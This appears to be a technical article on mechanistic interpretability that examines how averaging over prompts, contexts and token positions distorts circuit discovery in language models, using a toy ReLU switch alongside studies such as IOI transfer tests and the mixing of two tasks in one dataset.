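- The **descriptive graph** for a context asks the same question over the range seen in *that* context. In winter it lacks the edge.

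The descriptive graph never has an edge that the physical graph lacks, and the physical graph never has one that the union graph lacks.

Their second example shows why the distinction between the descriptive and physical graphs matters. At a weather station, the direction of the solar panels normally affects the power supply. One day it stops doing so, and the engineers find a broken pointing mechanism. Later the data show the same pattern, but this time they were collected at night. The descriptive graph loses the same edge in both cases, but the missing edge is evidence of a fault only in daylight, since at night the direction of the panels could not affect the power supply anyway. The distinction also helps locate the cause of a change. The physical graph can lose an edge only at a variable that the context affects directly, so if an edge disappears anywhere else, the cause must be further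 upstream.

At c = 0, the ReLU switch has one edge of each kind. The ineffective edge b → h2 is missing from both the physical and the descriptive graph, while the idle edge h2 → y is missing only from the descriptive graph. *Causal discovery with endogenous context variables* (Günther, Popescu and colleagues, 2024) uses what is effectively a ReLU as an example, Y = max(T, T₀) plus noise, in a context where T rarely exceeds the threshold T₀.

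Günther and colleagues also warn that selecting data by context can make unrelated variables appear related. For example, precipitation and the heat carried off by evaporation both influence soil moisture. If you keep only the data from dry soil, the two will appear related even if neither affects the other, because either little rain or strong evaporation can make soil dry. Similarly, if a researcher keeps only the prompts on which some attention head is active, features that separately activate the head may be correlated in those prompts even if they were unrelated in the full set.

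### What a graph learned from pooled contexts shows

At best, pooling data from several contexts gives the union graph. *Causal Structure Discovery from Distributions Arising from Mixtures of DAGs* (2020) shows how to learn this graph from a mixture and how to identify variables whose behavior differs between the mixed systems. But the union graph does not show which edges are active in the same context. For the switch, it contains both a → h1 → y and b → h2 → y. For the chain p → q → r above, it contains the complete path even though p never affects r along it.

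A single graph for all moments also tends to be crowded. Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) point out in *SPARTAN* that two billiard balls affect each other only when they collide, and two cars only when they are close. The single graph has to connect every ball to every other ball and every car to every other car, so it does little to explain any one moment.

Pooling can also produce edges that exist in no context. *Interventional Causal Discovery in a Mixture of DAGs* (2024) calls two variables an emergent pair if they have no edge between them in any of the mixed graphs but remain dependent in the mixture, whatever one conditions on. This happens, for example, if two unrelated quantities are both higher in one unrecorded context than in another. If the direction of an edge changes with the context, a single graph can be wrong in every context. *Contextual Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2023)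 compares its method, which predicts a separate graph for each context, with a fixed graph on such data. The fixed graph matched the true one in neither of the two contexts shown.

Researchers who study neural networks don't face these last two problems, because the edges of a computation graph have known directions and someone who changes an activation directly will not mistake a correlation for an effect. They still face the other two. The graph contains nearly everything, and some of its paths may never operate from end to end.

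One remedy is a separate graph for each context, but k independent switches can create up to 2ᵏ contexts, so ten could require 1,024 graphs. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (Rabel and Runge, 2025) gives the example of a map on which one link exists only in the southern half and another only in the eastern half, which creates four contexts. Its method tests each link for signs that it is present in only part of the data, without first sorting the data into contexts, and marks the changing links in a single union graph. This is also a good argument for labels in neural networks, which may have thousands of units that switch on and off.

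### From random variables to activations

No published study appears to fit an LDAG to the components of a trained transformer, so describing circuits in these terms is an interpretation rather than an established method. The closest match is a short passage by Rabel and colleagues, who treat a neural network as a causal model. In a dense network, every node in one layer is a parent of every node in the next, so the graph explains nothing. If the inputs are all pictures of cats, however, many activation functions are practically constant, so the descriptive graph is sparse. Rabel and colleagues call this an abstract observation and do not claim that it already helps explain networks.

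Other work combines neural networks with context-specific structure for different purposes. Lei and colleagues train a transformer to predict how objects move and read a graph from its attention. The graph changes from moment to moment, but it describes the objects rather than the transformer's components. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) reuses their architecture in the same way. Shen, Choi and Darwiche (2020), in *A New Perspective on Learning Context-Specific Independence*, fit a neural network to a probability table and extract CSIs from the network. These CSIs describe the function from the network's inputs to its outputs, not how the network computes it.

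In a neural network, the label on an edge u → v would be the set of settings of v's other parents at which v does not vary with u. To test whether a setting belongs in the label, a researcher would hold the other parents at their values on some prompt, replace u with its values on many other prompts, and check whether v ever changes. This requires no statistical independence test, but a finite number of replacements cannot prove that the edge has no effect at that setting.

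As with the switch, the result of patching depends on the replacement values. Using values from prompts in the same context tests the descriptive graph. Using values from all prompts tests something closer to the physical graph, although patching can also create combinations that neither graph covers.

A label concerns the effect of u on v, whereas the attribution score in a circuit search concerns the effect on the model's final output. In the chain p → q → r with c = 0, replacing p changes q but not r, so the edge p → q would get a score of zero even though it has no label for c = 0.

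For a single ReLU unit, one can write the label down exactly. Let v = ReLU(w·u + s), where w is the weight on u and s is the sum of everything else that enters the unit. If w·u varies and its largest value is M, the edge is ineffective exactly when

s ≤ −M

In the switch, M is 10 for a and s is −10c, which gives a threshold of c = 1. A label can therefore be a threshold on one number rather than a long list of cases.

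Transformers are less convenient, for several reasons. First, few effects through attention or SwiGLU units are exactly zero. If labels require exact independence, almost all of them would be empty, and the LDAG would be almost the same as the plain computation graph.

If we ignore effects smaller than some ε, the rules for combining labels no longer hold exactly. The fourth equality in the maximality example followed from three others, so if each of those is off by up to ε, the fourth can be off by 3ε. Errors add up in the same way when many edges are removed at once. The cutoff is also unstable, because small changes in the input can alter which of many weak edges a search keeps, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes. Putting a threshold on the attention weights instead may keep the wrong edges and drop the right one. Lei and colleagues point out that a model can predict well as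 long as it gives the relevant item some attention, even if irrelevant items get more. They avoided this problem by training their model with connections that are either on or off and a penalty on every connection, but that doesn't help with a model that is already trained.

Size is another obstacle. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that, with a separate node for each component at each token position, GPT-2 small has about 590,000 edges on an IOI prompt and Llama 3 8B has more than 25 million. Each label would have to cover the possible settings of all the other parents. Every parent is a vector, so nobody could list these settings by hand. Labels would have to be short rules, like the threshold for the ReLU unit, and someone would have to find the rules.

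Defining the context may be the hardest problem. In the switch example, the context is the variable c, but in a language model it may be a state spread over many activations, with no single node representing it. For example, *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) looks for one circuit that a model uses when it answers from a passage in the prompt and another that it uses when it ignores the passage and answers from memory. No single word in the prompt determines which the model will do, so the researchers had to build a set of test questions to imitate each condition and then search for a circuit in each.

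## What does averaging over a task do to the circuit that is reported?

In the usual search, an edge's score is its average over all the prompts of a task. If the prompts fall into several contexts, this average is a weighted sum. Let pₖ be the share of prompts in context k, and let sₖ(e) be the average score of edge e on those prompts. With n prompts in total,

s(e) = (1/n) Σₓ s(e, x) = Σₖ pₖ sₖ(e)

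Many different patterns of effects across prompts can give an edge the same average. A pooled score of 0.5 may come from an effect of 0.5 on every prompt, or from an effect of 1 on half the prompts or 5 on a tenth of them, with no effect on the rest. The search ranks these edges equally because it uses only the size of the average.

### Two routes in one circuit

The ReLU switch outputs a when c = 0 and b when c = 1. Suppose a = 3 and b = 7, c is 0 in half of the prompts and 1 in the other half, and every comparison prompt has a = 5, b = 2 and the same c as the original. Patching a → h1 raises the output by 2 when c = 0 and does nothing when c = 1, so its pooled score is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. The pooled score of b → h2 is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.5. Similarly, h1 → y scores 1 and h2 → y scores −2.5. Any cut-off below 1 on the absolute score therefore gives a circuit with both routes, a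 → h1 → y and b → h2 → y.

For either value of c, half of this circuit's edges contribute nothing, so its Jaccard similarity with the circuit for that context is 0.5. The circuit is still perfectly faithful, because it includes everything that either kind of prompt needs. But it is misleading to interpret, because it has paths from a and b to y and no edge from c. It looks like a network that adds a and b, while the real network selects one of them.

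### Rare mechanisms drop out

Suppose one mechanism handles 95% of the prompts and another handles the remaining 5%. They share no edges, and each edge has an effect of 1 on prompts where the model uses it and 0 elsewhere. Averaged over all prompts, each edge in the common mechanism scores 0.95 and each edge in the rare one scores 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.1, the search discards the rare mechanism. The resulting circuit recovers the model's full logit difference on 95% of the prompts and none of it on the rest. If the model's logit difference is the same on every prompt, mean faithfulness is 95%, above the usual target of 80%.

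An edge of the rare mechanism would need an effect of more than 2 on its own prompts to be included, since 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. But an edge with a weak effect of 0.15 on every prompt is included. Collecting more prompts doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of 0.05 more precise. Real mechanisms usually share some edges, so averaging rarely removes all of a rare one. Rai and colleagues expect that pooling may recover only part of a rare mechanism, which could be harder to notice than missing all of it.

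### Opposite effects cancel

If an edge has an effect of +2 in one context and −2 in another that is equally common, its pooled score is 0, so it ranks with the edges that do nothing even though it has an effect on every prompt.

In the ReLU switch, this can happen to the switch itself. The table shows how much y changes when each edge takes its value from a comparison prompt with a = 5, b = 2 and the other value of c.

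| Edge | Effect when c = 0 | Effect when c = 1 | Average | Average of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a → h1 | +2 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| b → h2 | 0 | −5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| c → h1 | −3 | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| c → h2 | +7 | −7 | 0 | 7 |
| h1 → y | −3 | +5 | +1 | 4 |
| h2 → y | +2 | −7 | −2.5 | 4.5 |

Both edges from c have a pooled score of exactly 0, so the search returns the same four edges as before. This time the circuit is wrong on every prompt. The ablated edges carry the comparison prompt's value of c, so the circuit outputs 7 when the network outputs 3, and vice versa. But the circuit and the network both have an average output of 5, and the average is 3.5 when everything is ablated. Faithfulness is therefore (5 − 3.5)/(5 − 3.5) = 1, a perfect score.

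Researchers mostly avoid this failure by measuring the logit difference, which usually falls in both contexts when they break a component that the model needs in both. If an edge helps in one context and hurts in the other, its effects can still cancel in the average.

Taking absolute values before averaging prevents scores from cancelling between prompts. In the last column of the table, all six edges have positive scores and c → h2 comes first. But the rare mechanism above would still have a score of 0.05, and the two routes would still end up in one circuit. Absolute values also hide whether an edge helps or hurts, and they make noise look like importance. Suppose an edge has no real effect, but its measured score varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the noise is normally distributed, the edge's average absolute score is about 0.4, which puts it ahead of an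 edge with a steady effect of 0.3. Averaging before taking absolute values is still the norm, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) does so.

### A blended reference value

Mean ablation involves another average, this time over the reference prompts. If c is 0 in half of them and 1 in the other half, its mean is 0.5. Putting this value into the switch gives

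h1 = ReLU(a − 5)
h2 = ReLU(b − 5)

The network is in this state in neither context. With a = 3 and b = 7, y becomes 2, although the unablated network would output 3 when c = 0 and 7 when c = 1. With a = 8 and b = 9, both units are on and y is 3 + 4 = 7. The measured effect of c is also misleading. For a = 3 and b = 7, ablation changes y by −1 when c = 0 and by −5 when c = 1, while flipping the switch changes it by +4 and −4 respectively.

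Mean ablation also preserves whatever the reference prompts share, and Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that this can determine whether an edge looks necessary. They studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same on every prompt. The edge therefore looks unnecessary when its value is replaced with one from another prompt, but essential under zero ablation, which deletes the information. Earlier researchers had found that three automatic methods got this circuit partly wrong, but they had tested methods that used values from other prompts against the circuit needed under zero ablation. When compared with the circuit needed under their own type of ablation, all three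 methods were perfect. Miller and colleagues conclude that there is no best circuit for a set of prompts until someone specifies the ablation.

### The ratio of means and the mean of ratios

The faithfulness score is also an average, and there are two ways to calculate it. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 10 on one prompt and 1 on another, the circuit's is 10 on the first and 0 on the second, and the empty circuit's is 0 on both.

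- The **ratio of means** is (10 + 0)/(10 + 1) = 0.91.
- The **mean of ratios** is (10/10 + 0/1)/2 = 0.5.

The standard faithfulness formula is a ratio of means, which equals the average of the per-prompt ratios weighted by the model's logit differences. If the logit difference is ten times larger on one of two prompts, the weights are 10/11 and 1/11. A circuit can therefore miss an entire mechanism and lose little faithfulness if the model uses that mechanism only on prompts where its logit difference is small.

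The mean of ratios weights every prompt equally, but it becomes unreliable when the model's logit difference on a prompt is close to zero. If the second prompt had a logit difference of 0.01 in the model and 1 in the circuit, its ratio would be 100 and the mean would be 50.5.

Miller and colleagues tried both formulas on the original IOI circuit, whose published faithfulness of 87% is a ratio of means. The mean of ratios was substantially higher, the opposite of the example above. The middle half of the scores for individual prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. Faithfulness was consistently higher when the sentence mentioned the subject first ("John and Mary") than when it mentioned the indirect object first. Ablating edges instead of whole components also raised the scores, as did using more reference prompts for the mean.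 Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit performs the task faithfully on average but not on many individual prompts, and recommended evaluating the worst case too.

Two years later, Wu and colleagues showed that the extreme scores are mostly harmless. They gave each prompt its own circuit, to rule out influence from other prompts, and the scores still varied wildly. On one prompt about subject–verb agreement, faithfulness was 0.27 away from 1 with a 31-edge circuit but about 80 away with a larger one. The worst scores came from prompts on which the full model's effect was close to zero. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on these prompts, so most of the apparent failure came from dividing by the model's near-zero effect. A second, subtler cause is that when the model's overall effect is weak, its most important edges weaken more than the rest, so a circuit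 of fixed size captures a smaller share of the total.

This accounts well for the scores in the tens of thousands of percent, but less well for the gap between the two name orders, which Miller and colleagues found with both formulas.

A pooled circuit can also be scored on each prompt. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) averages each MLP unit's score over arithmetic problems written in numerals, keeps the top 1% of units as the circuit, and then adds up each problem's own scores on those units. Accuracy was near zero on problems with a low total and rose with the total. This is some evidence against a hidden second mechanism in this case, because a second mechanism that handled the low-total problems should have let the models solve more of them.

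### Looking for the worst prompts

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for the prompts on which a circuit fails most badly, instead of averaging over prompts. They tested published circuits for three tasks: IOI, completing a year with a later one, and predicting the next parameter name in Python documentation (the docstring task). They measured failure by the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's output probabilities, which is 0 when the two are identical and grows as they differ more. This measure doesn't divide by the model's effect, so a weak effect cannot inflate it in the way Wu and colleagues describe.

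For each task, they tested a million pairs of a prompt and a comparison prompt. In the milder version of the test, the two prompts differed only in the part that determines the answer, so for IOI the place and the object stayed the same.

| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

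The worst IOI pair was more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. The prompts look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. GPT-2 small's top answer was "Stephen", while the circuit's was "Jacob", the repeated name that the circuit is supposed to suppress. The circuit for later years performed much better, and its top answers were valid years even on its ten worst pairs.

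In the harsher version, any prompt could be paired with any comparison prompt, and the mean for IOI rose to 5.15. The researchers argue that changing the place and the object shouldn't matter, because the published explanation of IOI gives them no role. But this version seems less fair to the circuit, because KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary and the circuit was only meant to explain the choice between two names. On several of the worst pairs, the circuit's top answer was "them" rather than a name.

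Many of the worst IOI prompts involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that some components outside the circuit might activate on romantic prompts but not on ordinary ones. This would be a good example of a rare mechanism that averaging had removed, but the evidence is weak. The dataset had only eight objects, nobody traced the components, and in the harsher test "basketball" appeared in four of the ten worst pairs, as often as "kiss".

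By their calculation, sampling 1,049 independent pairs is enough to put an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, but that bound gives no information about a mechanism that the model uses on one prompt in ten thousand.

More recently, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to replace sampling with proof. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and use verification software to bound the difference between their outputs. One of their guarantees covers every input within a small distance of the chosen examples. Another covers every set of values that the removed components can take on a range of inputs, so it doesn't depend on a single mean or sample. This second guarantee is demanding. In the switch example, a circuit that left out the edges from c would fail it, because c = 0 and c = 1 lead to different outputs. Hadad,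 Katz and Bassan have so far tested their method only on image models, where they found that tiny changes to the input could break circuits produced by the usual sampling methods. It isn't obvious what the same guarantee would mean for text, where two wordings of a sentence aren't a small numerical distance apart.

### Mixing two tasks on purpose

In a real dataset, nobody knows in advance which prompts use which mechanism. Rai and colleagues avoided this problem by combining two tasks in each dataset and searching for a single circuit. The four tasks were IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the model must remember which object is in which box. They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each only on tasks it could do reasonably well. This left one pair of tasks for GPT-2, three for Qwen and all six for Llama.

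Each search used 600 prompts, either all from one task or half from each. The circuit consisted of the top 5% of edges according to EAP-IG. The researchers then measured its faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task separately. These are the results for addition and entity binding in Llama:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
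| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. On entity binding it scores 0.70 against 0.60, but this difference probably means little, because resampling the test prompts alone could shift such scores by about 0.1.

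Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the binding circuit, and 2% were in neither. All three circuits were the same size, so the mixed circuit contained only 43% of the addition circuit's edges. It still matched that circuit's 0.92, which suggests that more than half of the addition circuit was unnecessary. The limit of roughly 50,000 edges, out of about a million, was generous, and a smaller one might not have left room for both mechanisms.

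The pattern was similar in the other pairs. With EAP-IG, no mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either of its tasks, while single-task circuits scored below 0.30 on the other task in 13 of 20 cases. In GPT-2, the circuit for sequence completion scored −0.47 on IOI, and the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. Patching every edge directly gave the same ordering for that pair, so the result does not come from the gradient approximation.

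High faithfulness on a mixed dataset therefore doesn't show that the model uses one mechanism for the whole dataset, or that the edges in the circuit ever work together on the same prompt. If the researchers had labeled the combined dataset as a single task, the faithfulness score would not have revealed the mistake.

A circuit found on a mix of tasks does not always include the full circuit for each task. With plain EAP, the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding in Llama scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on binding, although half of the prompts were about binding. The pooled score depends on pₖ × sₖ(e), so one task can dominate an even mix if its estimated effects are larger. That does not fully explain the failure, because the mixed circuit contained 73% of the edges in the binding circuit, and a count of shared edges would not have predicted such a low score. Either the missing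 edges were crucial or some of the edges added for addition interfered.

Rai and colleagues also varied the proportions in steps of 10%, without going below 10%. In GPT-2, when IOI made up 30% of the prompts, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the faithfulness of a circuit found on IOI alone. At 40%, the two were equally faithful. In Llama with EAP-IG, the mixed circuit was nearly as faithful on each task as that task's own circuit at every mixture tested. A mechanism therefore seems to be lost completely, as in the 95/5 example, only when it is much rarer or the circuit is much smaller than in these experiments.

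All of this concerns two obviously different tasks. To find out whether a single task contains mechanisms this distinct, the same researchers separately tested whether circuits transfer between variants of one task.

### Averaging over token positions

Most automatic methods pool scores over token positions as well as over prompts. An attention head at the second "John" in an IOI sentence may do something quite different from the same head at the last word, but the usual graph has one node for both. The edge's score on a prompt is then already a sum:

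s(e, x) = Σₜ s(e, x, t)

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* illustrates two ways in which summing an edge's scores across positions can mislead. First, positive and negative scores can cancel, which can leave important edges out of the circuit. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another has a total of 0 and ranks below an edge that scores 1 and 3. Second, summing favors edges with weak effects at many positions. An edge that scores 2 at a single position ranks below one that scores 1.5 at each of two positions, even though no other edge in this example has as strong an effect at any position.

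The researchers measured both problems on IOI in GPT-2 small. To test for cancellation, they compared a ranking that took absolute values at every position with one that first summed over positions. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% when they used one method on different subsets of the data. A similar comparison for the second problem gave 17.5% against 3.6%. The effect is real but moderate, since about five in six of the top edges stayed the same.

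Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) gives each component a separate node at each position. It also scores edges between positions, which ordinary EAP doesn't. These edges run through the attention heads' queries, keys and values. To score a key at an earlier position, for example, PEAP replaces that key with its counterfactual value, recomputes the head's output, and multiplies the change by the gradient, as in EAP. This captures the effect within the head exactly, including the shift in attention weights, and approximates only the effect on the rest of the network.

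Averaging scores over prompts is simple when all prompts have the same length and structure. For other datasets, the researchers divide each prompt into an ordered list of labeled spans, which they call a schema, so that "War" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another can both count as the subject. The method adds up the scores within each pair of spans and averages the totals over prompts. The researchers had a language model write the schemas and apply them to the prompts, which worked better when they also told it which tokens most influenced the model under study.

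They tested the method on the IOI, later-years and gender-bias tasks, using GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B. The position-aware circuits matched the model's top answer as often as ordinary circuits did, but with far fewer edges. On the later-years task, they had orders of magnitude fewer. Part of this reduction is automatic, because a circuit that doesn't distinguish positions must include each of its edges at every position.

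The choice of spans can bring back the original problem on a smaller scale. In the task of predicting a later year, one automatically written schema put all four digits of the starting year in a single span. Another separated the century from the last two digits, which the answer must exceed. Small circuits found with the first schema matched the model less often than those found with the second.

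Schemas also require the spans to come in the same order in every prompt, so a schema with separate spans for the subject and the indirect object could not cover both name orders in IOI. A schema with spans labeled "first name" and "second name" could, but it would average over prompts in which the two names swap roles.

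## Does a circuit found on one form of a task explain the others?

A task label such as "indirect object identification" covers many kinds of prompt. The names can come in either order, there can be three people instead of two, and the people can be called Person X and Person Y. A model that answers all of these correctly may use different computations for different forms. One way to check is a transfer test, which runs a circuit found on one form of the task on prompts in another form and measures how much of the model's behavior the circuit recovers.

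That number means little by itself, because a circuit of a given size explains some forms better than others. The useful comparison is with the circuit found on the target form. If f(C, D) is the faithfulness of circuit C on prompts D, the shortfall of form i's circuit on form j is

shortfall(i→j) = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

### An early test on IOI

The 26-head IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is supposed to discard the repeated name and output the other one. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues wrote prompts on which this method cannot work. Their DoubleIO prompts insert "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so both names occur twice. TripleIO prompts add another sentence about Mary, so the correct answer, Mary, occurs more often than John. They define faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference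 divided by the full model's.

| | Ordinary IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's logit difference | 3.48 | 2.12 | 1.23 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 3.12 | 2.72 | 3.17 |
| Faithfulness | 0.90 | 1.29 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better than the full model on the new prompts, where it should have failed. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation and called the effect S2 Hacking, after S2, the second mention of the subject. In the circuit, the second "John" is the only word with an intact path through the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads to the end of the prompt. Mean ablation removes the corresponding information about the second "Mary", so the S-Inhibition Heads always steer the Name Movers away from "John". In the full model, one S-Inhibition Head splits its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John".

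The researchers then searched for circuits on the new prompts. The circuits they found contained every head in the original circuit, plus extra edges from the added words, and the edge overlap was 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO. They concluded that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. A more cautious reading is that the model reuses the heads, but the original explanation of the circuit is wrong about how they respond when both names repeat. A transfer test that measured only a drop in faithfulness would not have revealed this.

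### 136 pairs of variants

Rai and colleagues, who ran the mixed-task experiment, also applied the transfer test on a much larger scale. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks and compared only variants that differ in one respect. For example, one IOI variant replaces the names with letters, and eight entity-binding variants use the same kind of eight-box list but differ in which position the question is about. For each variant, they searched for a circuit as in the mixing experiment, using the same three models (GPT-2 small, Qwen and Llama) and keeping the top 5% of edges. This gave 136 usable pairs.

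Faithfulness varies somewhat with the choice of test prompts, so a small shortfall is not evidence that a transfer failed. Each variant's noise floor was estimated by drawing two random resamples of its test set, measuring the faithfulness of its own circuit on both, and repeating this 2,000 times. The noise floor is the difference that only 5% of the repetitions exceeded. The median noise floor was 0.056. A transfer counts as a failure if the shortfall is larger than the noise floors of both variants.

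| Task | Variants | Pairs | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 7 | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 17 | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. The totals mostly describe entity binding, which supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, 56 of them from the eight position variants in two models. The pairs also aren't independent, because one poor circuit can make all seven of its pairs with the other variants fail.

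The largest failure that Rai and colleagues highlight is in Qwen, where the circuit for the first box does poorly on prompts about the eighth. Its faithfulness on those prompts is only 0.27, compared with 0.93 for the eighth-box circuit. The eighth-box circuit has no such shortfall on prompts about the first box, where it scores 1.22 and the first-box circuit scores 0.80.

The failures in arithmetic, which was tested only on Llama, are much smaller. No circuit fell more than about 0.03 short of the target variant's own circuit, but two pairs still count as one-way because the noise floors for this task are so low.

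In sequence completion, circuits transferred between variants in both directions every time. The three variants differ in how many preceding names the model has to match before it can continue the sequence. So a harder version of a task does not always require a different circuit, although the study did not change the syntax or the kind of words in this task.

### What the three outcomes can mean

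If two circuits work on each other's prompts, the variants probably depend on many of the same parts. This doesn't prove that the variants use the same mechanism, since a circuit with 5% of the model's edges may include parts that its own variant hardly needs.

A circuit may transfer in only one direction because one mechanism includes the other, because the two mechanisms partly overlap, or because one search returned a poor circuit. For example, on prompts with three boxes, Qwen's circuit for those prompts scores only 0.41, while its circuit for eight boxes scores 1.55. The test counts 1.55 as a success, although a score of 0.5 would be closer to the model's behavior.

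Rai and colleagues regard failure in both directions as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms. These are the seven cases:

| Model | Variants A and B | Shortfall of A's circuit on B | Shortfall of B's circuit on A | Noise floor | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI: names, letters | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Llama | IOI: names, letters | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
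| Qwen | IOI: names, letters | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Llama | IOI: three people, added filler sentence | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Qwen | Binding: positions 3, 8 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Binding: positions 4, 8 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Llama | Binding: positions 1, 8 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.45 |

The change from names to letters is the most convincing case of a circuit failing to explain another form of the task, because the failure occurs in all three models. It also occurred in GPT-2 when the researchers patched every edge directly, with shortfalls of 0.28 and 0.29, so the gradient approximation did not cause it. Two of the other cases only just exceed the noise floor in one direction.

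The noise floor also accounts only for variation in the choice of test prompts. A second search on new prompts from the same variant would return a somewhat different circuit, whose faithfulness might also differ. This variation could be considerable, since circuits found on separate halves of one variant's prompts had a Jaccard similarity of just 0.58. The median similarity between variants was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way. Random sets of edges scored 0.026.

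Edge overlap is therefore a poor substitute for running each circuit on the other's prompts. It doesn't distinguish two-way from one-way transfer, and it can be low even when transfer is perfect. Llama's circuits for adding two and three numbers have a similarity of 0.36, yet they work equally well on each other's prompts.

### Heads, blocks or neurons

Whether two prompts use "the same circuit" also depends on how much of the network each node covers. In the ReLU switch, h1 passes on a when c = 0, and h2 passes on b when c = 1. These two cases use different nodes if each unit is its own node, but the same node if the node is a whole MLP block containing both units.

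*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures how much this matters in five real models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks including IOI, addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, Li and Subramani took the top 10% of units as the prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units, and once with individual MLP neurons.

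They measured consistency and specificity. Consistency is the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they set the task's circuit to zero and recorded how far accuracy on the task fell, then measured the drop in accuracy on the same task when they zeroed each of the other five tasks' circuits instead. The specificity gap is the first drop minus the average of the others. A gap near zero means that removing the task's own circuit reduces accuracy about as much, on average, as removing another task's circuit.

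| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Units in a model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Median consistency | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 29.4 |

When circuits are made of large units, nearly every prompt of a task uses the same ones, but prompts from other tasks use them too. Circuits made of neurons are much more specific to their task, but hardly any neurons appear in even half of its prompts.

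MLP blocks account for much of the overlap between circuits. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attends to the beginning-of-text token, whatever the task. Even components that belonged to only one of two tasks' circuits were usually not specific to that task. Addition was the exception, since removing the components exclusive to it reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

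The low consistency of neurons doesn't necessarily mean that the model solves every prompt differently, because the top 10% still includes more than 20,000 neurons, many of which probably have tiny scores in a nearly arbitrary order. This can't fully explain the low consistency, though, since neurons were much less consistent than components at every circuit size tested. Sparse features, which researchers learn from activations as an alternative to neurons, were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent in the one model where Li and Subramani tried them.

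The contrast between large and small units persisted under mean ablation and with relevance patching, a second scoring method. But relevance patching and EAP-IG found quite different circuits. Their component-level circuits for the same task had a Jaccard similarity of 0.23, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average similarity of 0.56.

### Instructions, examples and longer numbers

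The form of a task can change much more than in these experiments. A user can ask a model for a word's antonym in plain English, or list a few pairs of antonyms and leave the last one incomplete. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found that accuracy on the same words could differ by a factor of four depending on the prompt. They looked for what they call lexical task heads, which are attention heads whose output, converted into words, describes the task. On questions about capitals, for example, one head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "cities", both after an instruction and after a list of countries and capitals.

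On average across 17 tasks, 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and examples. To test whether they also had the same function, the researchers recorded the heads' average output on each kind of prompt, scaled it up, and patched it into bare prompts such as "Japan:". Outputs from both kinds of prompt raised accuracy by similar amounts, but outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not.

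On prompts that the model got wrong, the heads tended to be less active, and boosting them corrected some of the answers. So two prompts can use the same parts and still lead to different answers because the parts respond more weakly to one of them, which a list of edges doesn't show.

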